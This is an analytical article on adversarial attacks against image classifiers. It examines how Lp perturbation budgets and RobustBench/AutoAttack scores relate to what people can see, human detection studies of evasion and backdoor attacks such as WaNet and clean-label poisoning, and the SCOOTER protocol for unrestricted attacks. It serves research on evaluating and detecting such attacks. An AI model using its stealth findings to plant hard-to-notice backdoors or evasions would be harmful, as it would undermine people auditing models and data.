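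Using the arrow keys could have shifted the thresholds in the other direction. Each press replaced one version of the photograph with the next in the same place, and people are good at spotting flicker. The international standard ISO/IEC 29170-2 uses flicker to find compression that viewers cannot see. In the test, as described in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025), one picture stays still while the one beside it alternates between the original and the compressed version, often eight times a second, and the viewer has to pick the one that doesn't flicker. Men, Lin and colleagues also use flicker to make distortions more visible in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021).

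A participant who tapped back and forth between versions would have had some of this advantage. One who only pressed forward would have had the harder task of comparing each picture with a nearly identical one while trying to remember the original. The experiment can't show which was more common. Either way, its thresholds apply to people who have seen the original and expect a change. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original, and the panda attack at 4 steps could be much harder for such a person to spot.

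An earlier experiment with much tighter controls also supports the central finding. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) compared how visible different directions of change are. On a calibrated screen, observers saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The researchers ran 120 trials per pattern and defined the threshold as the strength at which observers chose correctly 75% of the time. They took the patterns from mathematical models of vision. A model turns an image x into a list of responses f(x), and the matrix J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x) describes how strongly those responses shift when the image changes slightly. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the predicted threshold is proportional to 1/√λ, so the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the changes people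 should find easiest and hardest to see.

If perception followed the L2 norm, J would be the identity matrix and every direction would be equally visible. Berardino and colleagues used white noise to represent that prediction. In tests with 19 observers and six photographs, every model they had fitted to human ratings of image quality beat this baseline on at least one of the model's two patterns. The most successful models imitated an early stage of the visual system, in which cells adjust their responses to the surrounding brightness and contrast. The experiment supports the finding that visibility depends on direction, but it cannot confirm the panda's threshold of 4 because none of the patterns was an attack on a classifier.

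## RobustBench and what its scores certify

Pixel norms are a poor match for what people notice, but researchers still rank defences by them. The best-known ranking is RobustBench, which researchers at Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton maintain. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say they built it because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, yet it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail.

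A RobustBench score estimates robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. A score of 74% would imply that invisible tampering fails on at least 74% of images only if the budget included every change people cannot see. Someone who has read that changes within the budget are invisible could easily overlook this condition.

### How a model gets its score

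The leaderboards use photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (equally tiny pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. On the two CIFAR sets, the L-infinity budget is 8/255 and the L2 budget is 0.5. On ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, because there are far too many possible changes to check. RobustBench therefore estimates it with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each tried only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and they differ in the loss they try to increase. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. The score is the share of test images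 that the model still gets right after all four attacks.

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but when all four attacks fail, a fifth might still succeed. The score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it can be far too high. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was originally reported to have a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40%, mainly by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

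They took several precautions after cases like this. AutoAttack now issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the attacks that use the model's internals, since an attacker with less information shouldn't do better. The leaderboard also excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. It has a column for the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

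### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks networks on CIFAR-10 by their best known robust accuracy, which puts one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71%. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.10%. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25% for MeanSparse and puts a network by Wang and colleagues first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same two leaders.

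The newest figures for the other two leaderboards come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July comparison of all 186 RobustBench models in the four L-infinity and L2 rankings.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Leading model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
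| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bunzel uses only AutoAttack scores, so the two MeanSparse figures could also be lower under an adapted attack. He notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

CIFAR-10 scores on RobustBench have risen substantially while the budget has stayed at 8/255. The network by Mądry and colleagues that made this budget popular is listed at 44.04%, and the leader in a 2021 snapshot of the table had 66.56%. This is real progress against perturbations within the budget, whether or not people can see them.

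### The stated basis for the budgets

Croce and colleagues take their perturbation budgets from thresholds "established in the literature", chosen so that an image's true label "should stay the same" under any permitted change. Their formal definition of an adversarial perturbation has the same condition, which does not require the change to be invisible.

The condition is still demanding, because it covers every image of the kind the model is meant for and every pattern that fits the budget. It is plausible for most photographs at 8/255, but the paper's main text reports no test of it with people, so "should" describes the purpose of the budgets rather than a measured result.

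Croce and colleagues mention imperceptibility only in passing. RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, such as blur, which imitate natural damage to images. They write that these corruptions, unlike Lp perturbations, "are not imperceptible". This implies that Lp perturbations are imperceptible, but the sentence includes no perturbation budget, viewing conditions or evidence. Just before it, they describe the search for perturbation sets "more aligned with the human perception" as an active area of research, which seems inconsistent with the idea that Lp limits already ensure imperceptibility.

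The website provides no human evidence either. In its list of frequently asked questions, RobustBench explains why Lp robustness is still interesting, and the answer is a list of technical uses with no mention of what people see. The leaderboard is very exact about the budgets themselves. Its footnotes mark the models that used a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, a difference of a tenth of a step.

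### From a score to invisible changes

Suppose S is the set of changes that the budget allows and H is the set of changes that observers cannot see under some stated viewing conditions. Both sets can vary from image to image. For a classifier f, the true robust accuracy on S is

R(S) = the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

and R(H) is the same quantity for the invisible changes. Leaving the image alone counts as a change of zero, which belongs to both sets, so neither quantity can exceed the accuracy on unaltered images.

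If H lies inside S on every image, a model that withstands everything in S also withstands everything in H, so R(H) is at least R(S). If S lies inside H, R(H) is at most R(S) by the same reasoning. If each set contains changes that the other lacks, R(S) gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on R(H).

Take 100 test images, of which a classifier gets 94 right when they are unaltered, and suppose that R(S) is 70%.

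| How the sets are related | Possible values of R(H) |
|---|---|
| Every invisible change is within the budget (H inside S) | 70% to 94% |
| Every change within the budget is invisible (S inside H) | 0% to 70% |
| Neither | 0% to 94% |

In the first row, some of the 24 images that the attack makes the classifier misclassify may require visible changes, so R(H) can be higher than 70%. In the second row, invisible changes cause all 24 errors, and invisible changes outside the budget might cause errors on any of the other 70 images.

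Those figures assume that R(S) is known, but RobustBench reports an attack-based score, A. Suppose A is 74% because, for four of the images, a successful change exists but AutoAttack failed to find it. If S lies inside H, then R(H) ≤ R(S) ≤ A, so A is still a valid ceiling on R(H), though a looser one than R(S). If H lies inside S, then R(H) ≥ R(S) and A ≥ R(S), so R(H) could be above or below A. In the example, R(H) could be 71%, below the published 74%. In practice, nobody knows how many successful changes AutoAttack missed.

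A guarantee therefore needs a certified lower bound, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the label on at least a certain share of images. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has such a proof. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so the true value lies in a range 0.4 points wide. If the 8/255 budget contained every invisible change, this network would be guaranteed to withstand invisible changes on at least 32.24% of the test images. Making the network certifiable greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%. The maintainers accept certified models but concentrate on upper bounds, because certified lower bounds are often far below the true value.

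Papers that call their perturbations imperceptible usually assert that people cannot see any of the changes the benchmark allows. If so, a model's accuracy against all invisible changes can be no higher than its score, but it could be lower, so a high score gives no assurance about invisible attacks in general. To give that assurance, the benchmark would have to allow every change that people cannot see, including patterns that no one has tried in an attack.

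The thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured suggest that, for ImageNet-sized photographs, some perturbations within RobustBench's limit are visible and some outside it are not. The typical participant had noticed an attack on the panda by 4 steps but missed a rectangle on the cat at 30.

A score can still be useful when the sets only partly overlap. The invisible changes within the budget are a subset of S, so the true robust accuracy on them is at least R(S). If H lies inside S on all but a share q of the images, R(H) is at least R(S) − q. With R(S) at 70% and q at 10%, R(H) would be at least 60%. To use this formula, researchers would have to estimate q by testing people, and they would still need a certified bound for R(S).

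An upper bound is easier to get. Every successful attack produces an altered image, which researchers could show to observers beside the original. If the observers can't see the change, the model has failed on H, however the sets are related. RobustBench records how many images the attacks succeeded on, but not how many of those changes were invisible.

### Budgets without a common scale

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes to the same picture, which suggests that they don't both mark the limit of what people can see. Changing every value by the full 8/255 allowed on the L∞ leaderboard gives an L2 length of about 1.74, some 3.5 times the L2 leaderboard's limit of 0.5. An attacker who spread the L2 budget evenly could change each value by only about 2.3/255.

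The L2 and L-infinity leaderboards each permit changes that the other forbids. The L2 budget lets an attacker move a single value by 127 steps, about 16 times the L-infinity limit of 8, or turn one black pixel dark grey, with red, green and blue values of about 73. But it covers only 254 changes of 8 steps each, so an attacker making changes of that size must leave more than nine-tenths of the picture's values alone.

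| Leaderboard | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, L-infinity 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| CIFAR, L2 0.5 | 127 steps | 2.3 steps | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 4 steps | 4 steps | 6.09 |

(The ImageNet length is for a crop of 224 by 224 pixels.)

The ImageNet budget allows each value to change by half as much as the CIFAR budget does, but an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the largest perturbation allowed has an L2 norm 3.5 times as large. Which perturbation is harder to see depends on the images' content and their size on the screen, and neither budget accounts for these.

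Bunzel finds an average robust accuracy of 76.36% on the CIFAR-10 L2 leaderboard and 53.44% on the L-infinity one, and describes the L2 budget as a weaker threat. It is weaker in the sense that attacks succeed less often, but that doesn't mean L2 perturbations are harder to see. A model with 87% on one leaderboard and a model with 74% on the other were tested under different limits, and their scores can't be converted into a common measure of resistance to invisible changes.

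### The maintainers' defence

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp perturbations "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness", and acknowledge that other researchers have criticised it. The same containment argument supports this wording, with label-preserving changes in place of invisible ones. If every change within the budget preserves the true label, a model that withstands all label-preserving changes must also withstand all changes within the budget. A low score therefore rules out general robustness, but a high score doesn't establish it, because many label-preserving changes are far outside the budget. If changes within the budgets preserve the true label, as the maintainers intend, their position holds without any assumption about what people can see.

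The RobustBench paper also argues that Lp robustness has uses beyond security, citing research that applies it to transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), to making networks easier to interpret, and to stabilising the training of image generators. Among the models on the leaderboard, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to classify images from other sources more accurately. However, most of those trained for the L-infinity budget were underconfident (right more often than their stated probabilities implied), and many were worse at recognising when an image was unlike anything in their training data.

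These uses are a good reason to keep the benchmark, and none of them requires the perturbations to be invisible. For security, however, it matters which changes an attacker will actually make. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, since the perturbations they test may not represent all realistic threats.

Making a model robust to changes within the budget also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models classify 93.65% of unaltered images correctly on average, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model. The most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points behind the best ordinary one. Network design explains some of that gap, but in Bunzel's comparison robust ImageNet models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or the closest standard design. Developers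 accept this loss to protect against every change within the budget, including changes that people would notice, but the protection does not necessarily extend to invisible changes outside it.

### Detection by software

The opposite complaint is that the perturbations are too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because even simple detection programs find almost all of the images it alters.

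Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network with no special defence. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of finer and coarser detail, and trained a standard classifier to tell altered from unaltered images by the strength of each pattern. One version of the detector used the image itself, and another used the network's internal responses to it. To estimate how often an attack would both fool the network and escape detection, they multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed.

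On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but the better image-based detector caught every altered image. It missed 53% of the images from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that will alter the label, and 43% of those from the L2 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also reported 100% detection on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet with an image-based detector at 8/255.

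Miss rates say little without false-alarm rates, for software as much as for people. Lorenz and colleagues don't list false alarms, but they do give F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. The miss rates come in steps of a third of a percent, which points to 300 altered test images per attack. If there were also 300 unaltered ones, the F1 scores imply the following rates for the image-based detector:

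| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 8% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 74% | 38% |
| DeepFool | 47% | 42% |
| L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | 57% | 56% |

The detector was therefore close to guessing on the last two attacks, which supports the claim that they are much harder to detect than AutoAttack at 8/255. But the difference is partly due to the size of the changes. DeepFool and the L2 attack are designed to keep their changes small, while AutoAttack may use the whole budget, since RobustBench uses it to test whether any permitted change succeeds. Lorenz and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the test with smaller budgets. At 1/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on only 56% of images, and just 15% of all images both fooled the network and escaped the detector.

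These findings are compatible with a RobustBench score, which concerns whether a change that fools the model exists, not whether a program could detect it. The detection result also depends on the attacker ignoring the detector. Croce and colleagues note that many published defences later failed against attacks designed for them, and a detector could fail the same way.

Machine detection also doesn't show that people can see the change. The clearest evidence comes from a version of the test that used 32-pixel ImageNet pictures and a budget of half a step, which is too fine for an 8-bit image file to record. The detector that examined the network's responses still performed well above chance, flagging about 82% of the altered pictures and 32% of the unaltered ones, on the same assumption about the number of unaltered images.

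Lorenz and colleagues write that AutoAttack appears to alter images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", even at smaller perturbation budgets. If that were true, those budgets would violate RobustBench's assumption that perturbations preserve an image's label. But their detectors only distinguish altered images from unaltered ones, and the 2021 paper reports no experiment in which people say what an image shows.

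By February 2024, the abstract of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* had added "and human observers" to the simple algorithms it credits with near-perfect detection. The detection rates in the 2021 paper all come from software, so they cannot support the claim about human observers.

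## A detection study of twenty published attacks

Lorenz and colleagues used software to judge whether altered images stand out, while Liu and colleagues asked people. Liu's team rebuilt twenty published attacks, ran them on six standard datasets and sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions. In six weeks they collected 1,526 responses, containing 30,369 judgments of single images or pairs.

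### The attacks

Ten of the twenty are evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a finished model. They include the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually called Carlini-Wagner. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered training images or tampers with the network during development, so that the model gives a chosen label whenever a trigger appears in an image. Some attacks have more than one version, so there are 23 settings in all.

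Twelve settings add faint noise to the whole image. Five paste in a visible patch, such as a small black-and-white square. The remaining six transform the whole picture, for example by shifting its colours or blending in a cartoon cat. One of these six is WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which warps the image slightly. Nguyen and Tran argue that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape.

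Liu and colleagues used a default perturbation budget of 8/255 for evasion attacks that need one. The images came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of German traffic signs and three sets of digits: house numbers from Google Street View, synthetic digits on random backgrounds, and MNIST-M, which combines handwritten digits with pieces of colour photographs.

### Three kinds of observer

Each questionnaire had 20 items and put the student in one of three positions.

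In the first test, the student saw an original image beside a second version and said whether the two looked identical. This side-by-side comparison addresses the strict meaning of "imperceptible". In a tenth of the pairs, the second image was an exact copy.

In the second test, the student saw three clean images from a dataset, then marked 20 other images from the same dataset as benign or suspicious. The third test was the same but without the clean examples. Both are single-image tests, so they address the looser claim that nobody would suspect an altered image. None of the three tests measures whether people would still give an altered image its original label.

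| Share flagged | Original alongside | Clean images for reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Unaltered images | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 98.6% | 33% to 39% | 33% to 39% |
| WaNet | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |

No attack in the study was strictly invisible. WaNet and Carlini-Wagner were the hardest to detect beside their originals, but students still answered "different" for 28.5% of WaNet pairs and 23.3% of Carlini-Wagner pairs, four to five times the rate for identical pairs. (The two figures may be swapped, since Liu and colleagues later call WaNet the stealthiest attack in this condition.) Students flagged 11 of the 23 settings more than 85% of the time, even though the median questionnaire took only 91 seconds, or about four and a half seconds per pair.

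### Which attacks people caught

Patches were the easiest to detect, as expected, since a patch has to be conspicuous enough for a network to learn it. Students flagged them 92.7% of the time when they saw the original alongside and 89.0% of the time when they had only clean examples for reference.

The noise-based evasion attacks matter most for claims about perturbation budgets. Students flagged images from these nine attacks 62.0% of the time when they saw the altered image beside the original. Carlini-Wagner lowers that average, so the other eight must average about 66% or 67%. When students had clean examples for reference, they flagged 49.4% of images from all nine attacks, compared with 12.46% of unaltered images. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 "appears to be too strong to be unnoticeable".

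Carlini-Wagner probably did better because it makes much smaller changes. It altered each pixel value by an average of 1.2 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with 5.3 for projected gradient descent and 7.6 for the fast gradient sign method.

The size of the perturbation doesn't explain WaNet's result. The mean squared change in its images was 46, compared with 35 for projected gradient descent and under 4 for Carlini-Wagner. Moving an edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the pixel values along it considerably, but the edge still looks plausible.

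Backdoors that use noise were detected more often than the evasion attacks, at rates of roughly 70% to 80%. One of them, HiddenTrigger, is a clean-label attack, meaning its poisoned training images keep their correct labels so that a person checking the data will find nothing wrong. Its mean squared change was 121, more than three times that of projected gradient descent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger too faint for people to see is also hard for a network to learn.

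Detection of the filter and the other whole-picture transformations depended most on what the student could compare them with. As a group, these transformations had a detection rate of 72.9% when they were shown beside the original and about 50% in the other two conditions.

### More detections, less sensitivity

Students without reference images flagged 67.9% of the altered images, compared with 62.2% for students with references. Liu and colleagues had expected the students without references to be the weakest observers. They acknowledge that false alarms also rose, but they still use the result to reject the idea that adversarial examples are likely to go unnoticed by novices who don't know the dataset.

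The false alarms undercut that conclusion. The pooled rates give these values of d′, the measure of sensitivity:

- with references: d′ = z(0.622) − z(0.1246) ≈ 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46
- without references: d′ = z(0.679) − z(0.2370) ≈ 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18

So sensitivity was lower without references, and the extra detections came from a greater readiness to say yes. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula for the criterion, c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A positive value means a preference for saying no. In the detection study, c falls from about 0.42 with references to 0.13 without them.

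Given their d′ of 1.46, the students with references would be expected to catch about 77% of the altered images if they relaxed their criterion until they also flagged 23.70% of the clean ones. The other group caught 67.9% at that false-alarm rate.

A cruder comparison needs no theory of perception. If the students with references had gone back over the images they had passed and flagged 12.8% of them at random, their false-alarm rate would have risen to 23.7% and their detection rate to 67.1%. That is less than a percentage point below the detection rate without references, so nearly all of the apparent improvement in detection without references could have come from flagging more images at random.

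Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 training images, of which 100 are poisoned. At the rates in the study, an auditor with references would catch 62 of the poisoned images and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean ones. An auditor without references would catch 68 and wrongly flag about 2,350. Someone who must miss as few poisoned images as possible might accept the extra false flags, and to this extent Liu and colleagues have a point. But the auditor with references could also catch more poisoned images by flagging more readily, and would wrongly flag fewer clean images for the same number caught.

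By the same calculation, WaNet's d′ is about 0.23 with references and 0.27 without, so sensitivity hardly changed even though the detection rate nearly doubled. With only about 400 judgments per condition in each setting, the difference in d′ could easily be chance. For the Instagram filter, the published detection rates of 33% to 39% imply a d′ of 0.7 to 0.9 with references but only 0.3 to 0.4 without them. A few clean examples apparently helped students recognise that the colours were wrong for the dataset, even though the detection rates were similar.

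These d′ values apply only to the single-image conditions. In the side-by-side test, the observer judges the difference between two pictures, which needs a different model, so the 2.3 that the formula would give does not apply.

### What pooling can hide

The calculation treats all the answers in a condition as if one person had given them about one kind of image. *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, a psychology paper on visual judgments, describes separate estimates for each person as the ideal but accepts pooling when individuals give few answers. Pooling is hard to avoid here because we cannot estimate a usable false-alarm rate for a student who judged 20 images, only a few of them clean.

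Pooling can still distort the result. Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008) show this for tests of word memory in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*. In one example, people have a d′ of 2 for every word but use a criterion 2 units lower for half the words. Pooling their answers gives an estimate of 1.43, and collecting more data doesn't correct it.

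Something similar must have happened with the students. They flagged 48.8% of clean MNIST-M images without references and 30.3% with them, probably because digits pasted onto scraps of photographs look odd even before an attack. The rate for clean ImageNet photographs stayed under 5.5% in both conditions. Because the datasets differed more without references, pooling probably lowered d′ more in that condition, which would exaggerate the fall.

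A rough correction suggests that this explains only a small part of the gap. The correction assumes that the six datasets had equal shares of the answers and the same d′, that ImageNet's false-alarm rate was 5.5%, and that the other four datasets (leaving out MNIST-M) shared a single rate. The d′ values that fit the published averages are then about 1.55 with references and 1.30 without, so the gap hardly narrows. It could nearly disappear if the false-alarm rates for those four datasets also differed widely when students had no references, but not when they had them.

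Some attacks were also much easier to detect than others. With references, d′ was about 0.23 for WaNet and 3.5 for the square patch, so an average of 1.46 describes neither. Mixing such different attacks also makes impressions of altered images vary more than impressions of clean ones, while the simple formula assumes equal spread. If the altered images have a spread σ times that of the clean ones, the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the clean images' spread, is σz(hits) − z(false alarms). By this measure, the two conditions are equal only when σ is about 2.8. That is a large difference in spread, though a smaller one combined with uneven false alarms could also make the conditions equal.

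The published rates therefore make a loss of sensitivity likely but do not prove it. Because they are pooled, they cannot support the claim that people without references are just as good at telling altered images from clean ones. Hit and false-alarm rates for each dataset and attack would allow a much better test.

### Image size and content

Five of the six datasets consist of tiny images. A CIFAR-10 image is less than a centimetre wide on an ordinary monitor, so Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their original size and added white borders to bring them to 200 by 200 pixels. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to the same dimensions.

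As with printed figures, enlarging an image can make noise easier to see and shrinking it can weaken the noise, so part of the difference between ImageNet and the other datasets may come from how the images were displayed. But some enlargement is reasonable, because anyone inspecting a CIFAR-10 image would probably zoom in.

Students found noise harder to spot in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, than in synthetic digits on clean backgrounds. Most attacks on the digits looked highly suspicious to them. Computed similarity scores hardly differed between the datasets. Small patches were also harder to find in ImageNet images. A square of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only about 0.03% of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

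Because the overall averages mostly describe enlarged small images, the finding about a budget of 8 applies fairly directly to RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses the same L-infinity budget. It applies less well to the ImageNet leaderboard, where the budget is half as large and noise is harder to see in the pictures. Liu and colleagues describe Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet as "quite stealthy to human eyes", so their results don't rule out hard-to-see attacks on detailed photographs.

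### The crowd-worker trial

The researchers had first planned to run all three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Sen and colleagues recruited their participants. They tried the side-by-side test with 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each, open only to workers whose earlier clients had approved more than 95% of their work. Every questionnaire contained two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones.

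The workers called about half of the pairs "different" in both cases. Anyone who looked at two unrelated pictures would see that they differ, so the workers were evidently not looking. Liu and colleagues attributed the problem to fraudulent workers or bots, and abandoned the trial because of the cost and the poor data.

Without those checks, the trial could have strongly supported the attackers' claims, because random answers give a d′ of zero, just as perfect invisibility would. Screening on the four checks would have helped, but someone answering at random still has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing all of them, so if all 200 questionnaires had been random, about 12 would have passed.

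### Students as judges

The students were demanding judges. In the questionnaires, Liu and colleagues asked them to act as auditors and look for differences or suspicious images. All were studying computer science at an advanced level, and some already knew about machine learning or even adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues chose them for this background, to stand in for system administrators and people who use machine learning at work.

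People who aren't looking for an attack can miss things far more obvious than one. In an experiment by Nartker and colleagues, participants counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a display. An extra shape crossed the display for five seconds, and 57.3% of those who were shown it said they had noticed nothing new. Some of these denials reflect caution about reporting rather than a failure to see. In another of their experiments, participants who denied noticing a red line still picked the correct side of the display 63.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even so, an attack that a student flags in an audit could easily get past someone scrolling through photographs.

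The students could have been more demanding judges. In the single-image test with references, they spent a median of 66 seconds on 20 images, and nobody had taught them what each attack looks like. Nguyen and Tran, however, explained how WaNet works to their 40 participants before showing them clean and warped versions of 25 traffic signs, mixed together. The participants correctly flagged 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 1.2, roughly five times the value for the students with references in the larger study. Using traffic signs must have helped, because people know that a round sign should be round, and one of the two most frequently detected examples was a circle that wasn't quite circular.

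Nguyen and Tran nevertheless present the result as evidence that WaNet is hard to detect "even with trained people", noting that participants missed 38.6% of the warped signs and that random answers would miss 50%. WaNet was much harder to spot than the four older attacks they tested. But random answers would also have flagged half of the clean signs, and these participants flagged only about a sixth.

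## SCOOTER and the attacks that abandon pixel limits

The Instagram filter that Liu and colleagues tested is an unrestricted attack. Such attacks have no perturbation budget and may recolour a photograph, change its textures or redraw it with an image generator.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) proposed removing the limit on pixel changes altogether. Its attack searches a generator's possible outputs for an image that belongs to a chosen class but fools the classifier. Most later attacks instead alter an existing picture. They are appealing partly because the usual defences, such as smoothing an image or training a network against an Lp budget, are not designed for changes like a wall turning a different colour.

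Without a pixel limit, other researchers have no number to test, so any claim of invisibility has to rest on tests with people. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) acknowledges that unrestricted changes "may be noticeable to humans", and therefore keeps its recolouring within ranges that people see as natural. Other papers are more confident. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes its images as photorealistic, and its public code is named "Big-but-Invisible". *Natural Color Fool* (2022) says that unrestricted attacks can produce "human-imperceptible" images. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) says that people find its changes difficult to detect.

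SCOOTER is a framework for testing such claims. Fazlija and colleagues outlined a prototype in *How Real Is Real?* (2024), released their first full results in July 2025 and have since revised the paper.

### Looking real on average

In SCOOTER, observers rate each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counts as imperceptible if its images look about as real, on average, as unaltered photographs do. If μ_real and μ_modified are the two average ratings, the condition is

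|μ_real − μ_modified| ≤ Δ

where Δ is the tolerance, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 points.

This definition applies to images seen on their own, so it covers the looser claim that nobody would suspect the image, not strict invisibility. Each observer rates a random selection of images, which may not include both versions of a photograph, and never compares the two side by side. ACA, one of the attacks in the study, produces images that only vaguely resemble the originals, but they could still pass if they looked like genuine photographs.

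### The protocol

Participants come from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. They must use a desktop or laptop computer, and the study takes about 18 minutes and pays £9 an hour. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack costs about £215.

Participants must first pass a colour-vision test, because most unrestricted attacks change colours. They look at five patterns of coloured dots and identify the digit in each or report that there isn't one, and a single mistake disqualifies them.

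They then read an explanation of common edits, such as filters, recolouring, noise and unnaturally sharp edges. Next, they have to identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, each with one real and one edited image. Fazlija and colleagues made the edits by hand with an online photo editor, so that this comprehension check wouldn't train people to recognise any particular attack.

In the main part, each person rates 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted pictures, which an attentive person should rate as modified. The other three are images with written instructions to choose a particular rating. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded. Someone who picked ratings at random would have a 40% chance of passing each corrupted picture and a 20% chance of passing each instruction, so less than 1% of random raters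 would avoid exclusion.

For the first attack, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 participants, of whom 74 remained. The colour-vision check removed 17, the comprehension check 16 and the attention checks five, while another 16 left or had technical problems.

One person's 100 ratings are not 100 independent pieces of evidence, since some people are suspicious of everything and some photographs look odd to everyone. Fazlija and colleagues therefore analyse the ratings with a mixed-effects model, which separates these influences from the effect of the attack. A simple model of this kind is

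rating = a + b × altered + person + image + noise

where "altered" is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one. The "person" term is how generous that observer is compared with the average, and the "image" term is how real that picture looks compared with others of its kind. The number b estimates how much the attack changes the average rating.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

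Most experiments look for a difference. The usual test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were zero, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. To show that an attack is imperceptible, researchers need the opposite conclusion, that people can't tell the images apart. A non-significant result doesn't establish this, because a small enough study would produce one for almost any attack. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" and found that the claim rested on a non-significant result in almost all of them.

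No study can show that a gap is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin m, which the researchers choose in advance. The standard method uses two one-sided tests. If D is the observed gap and SE is its standard error (the typical error from sampling), the two test statistics are

t_L = (D + m) / SE

t_U = (D − m) / SE

A large positive t_L is evidence that the true gap is above −m, and a large negative t_U is evidence that it is below +m. Both tests have to be significant, which at the 5% level is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lying between −m and +m.

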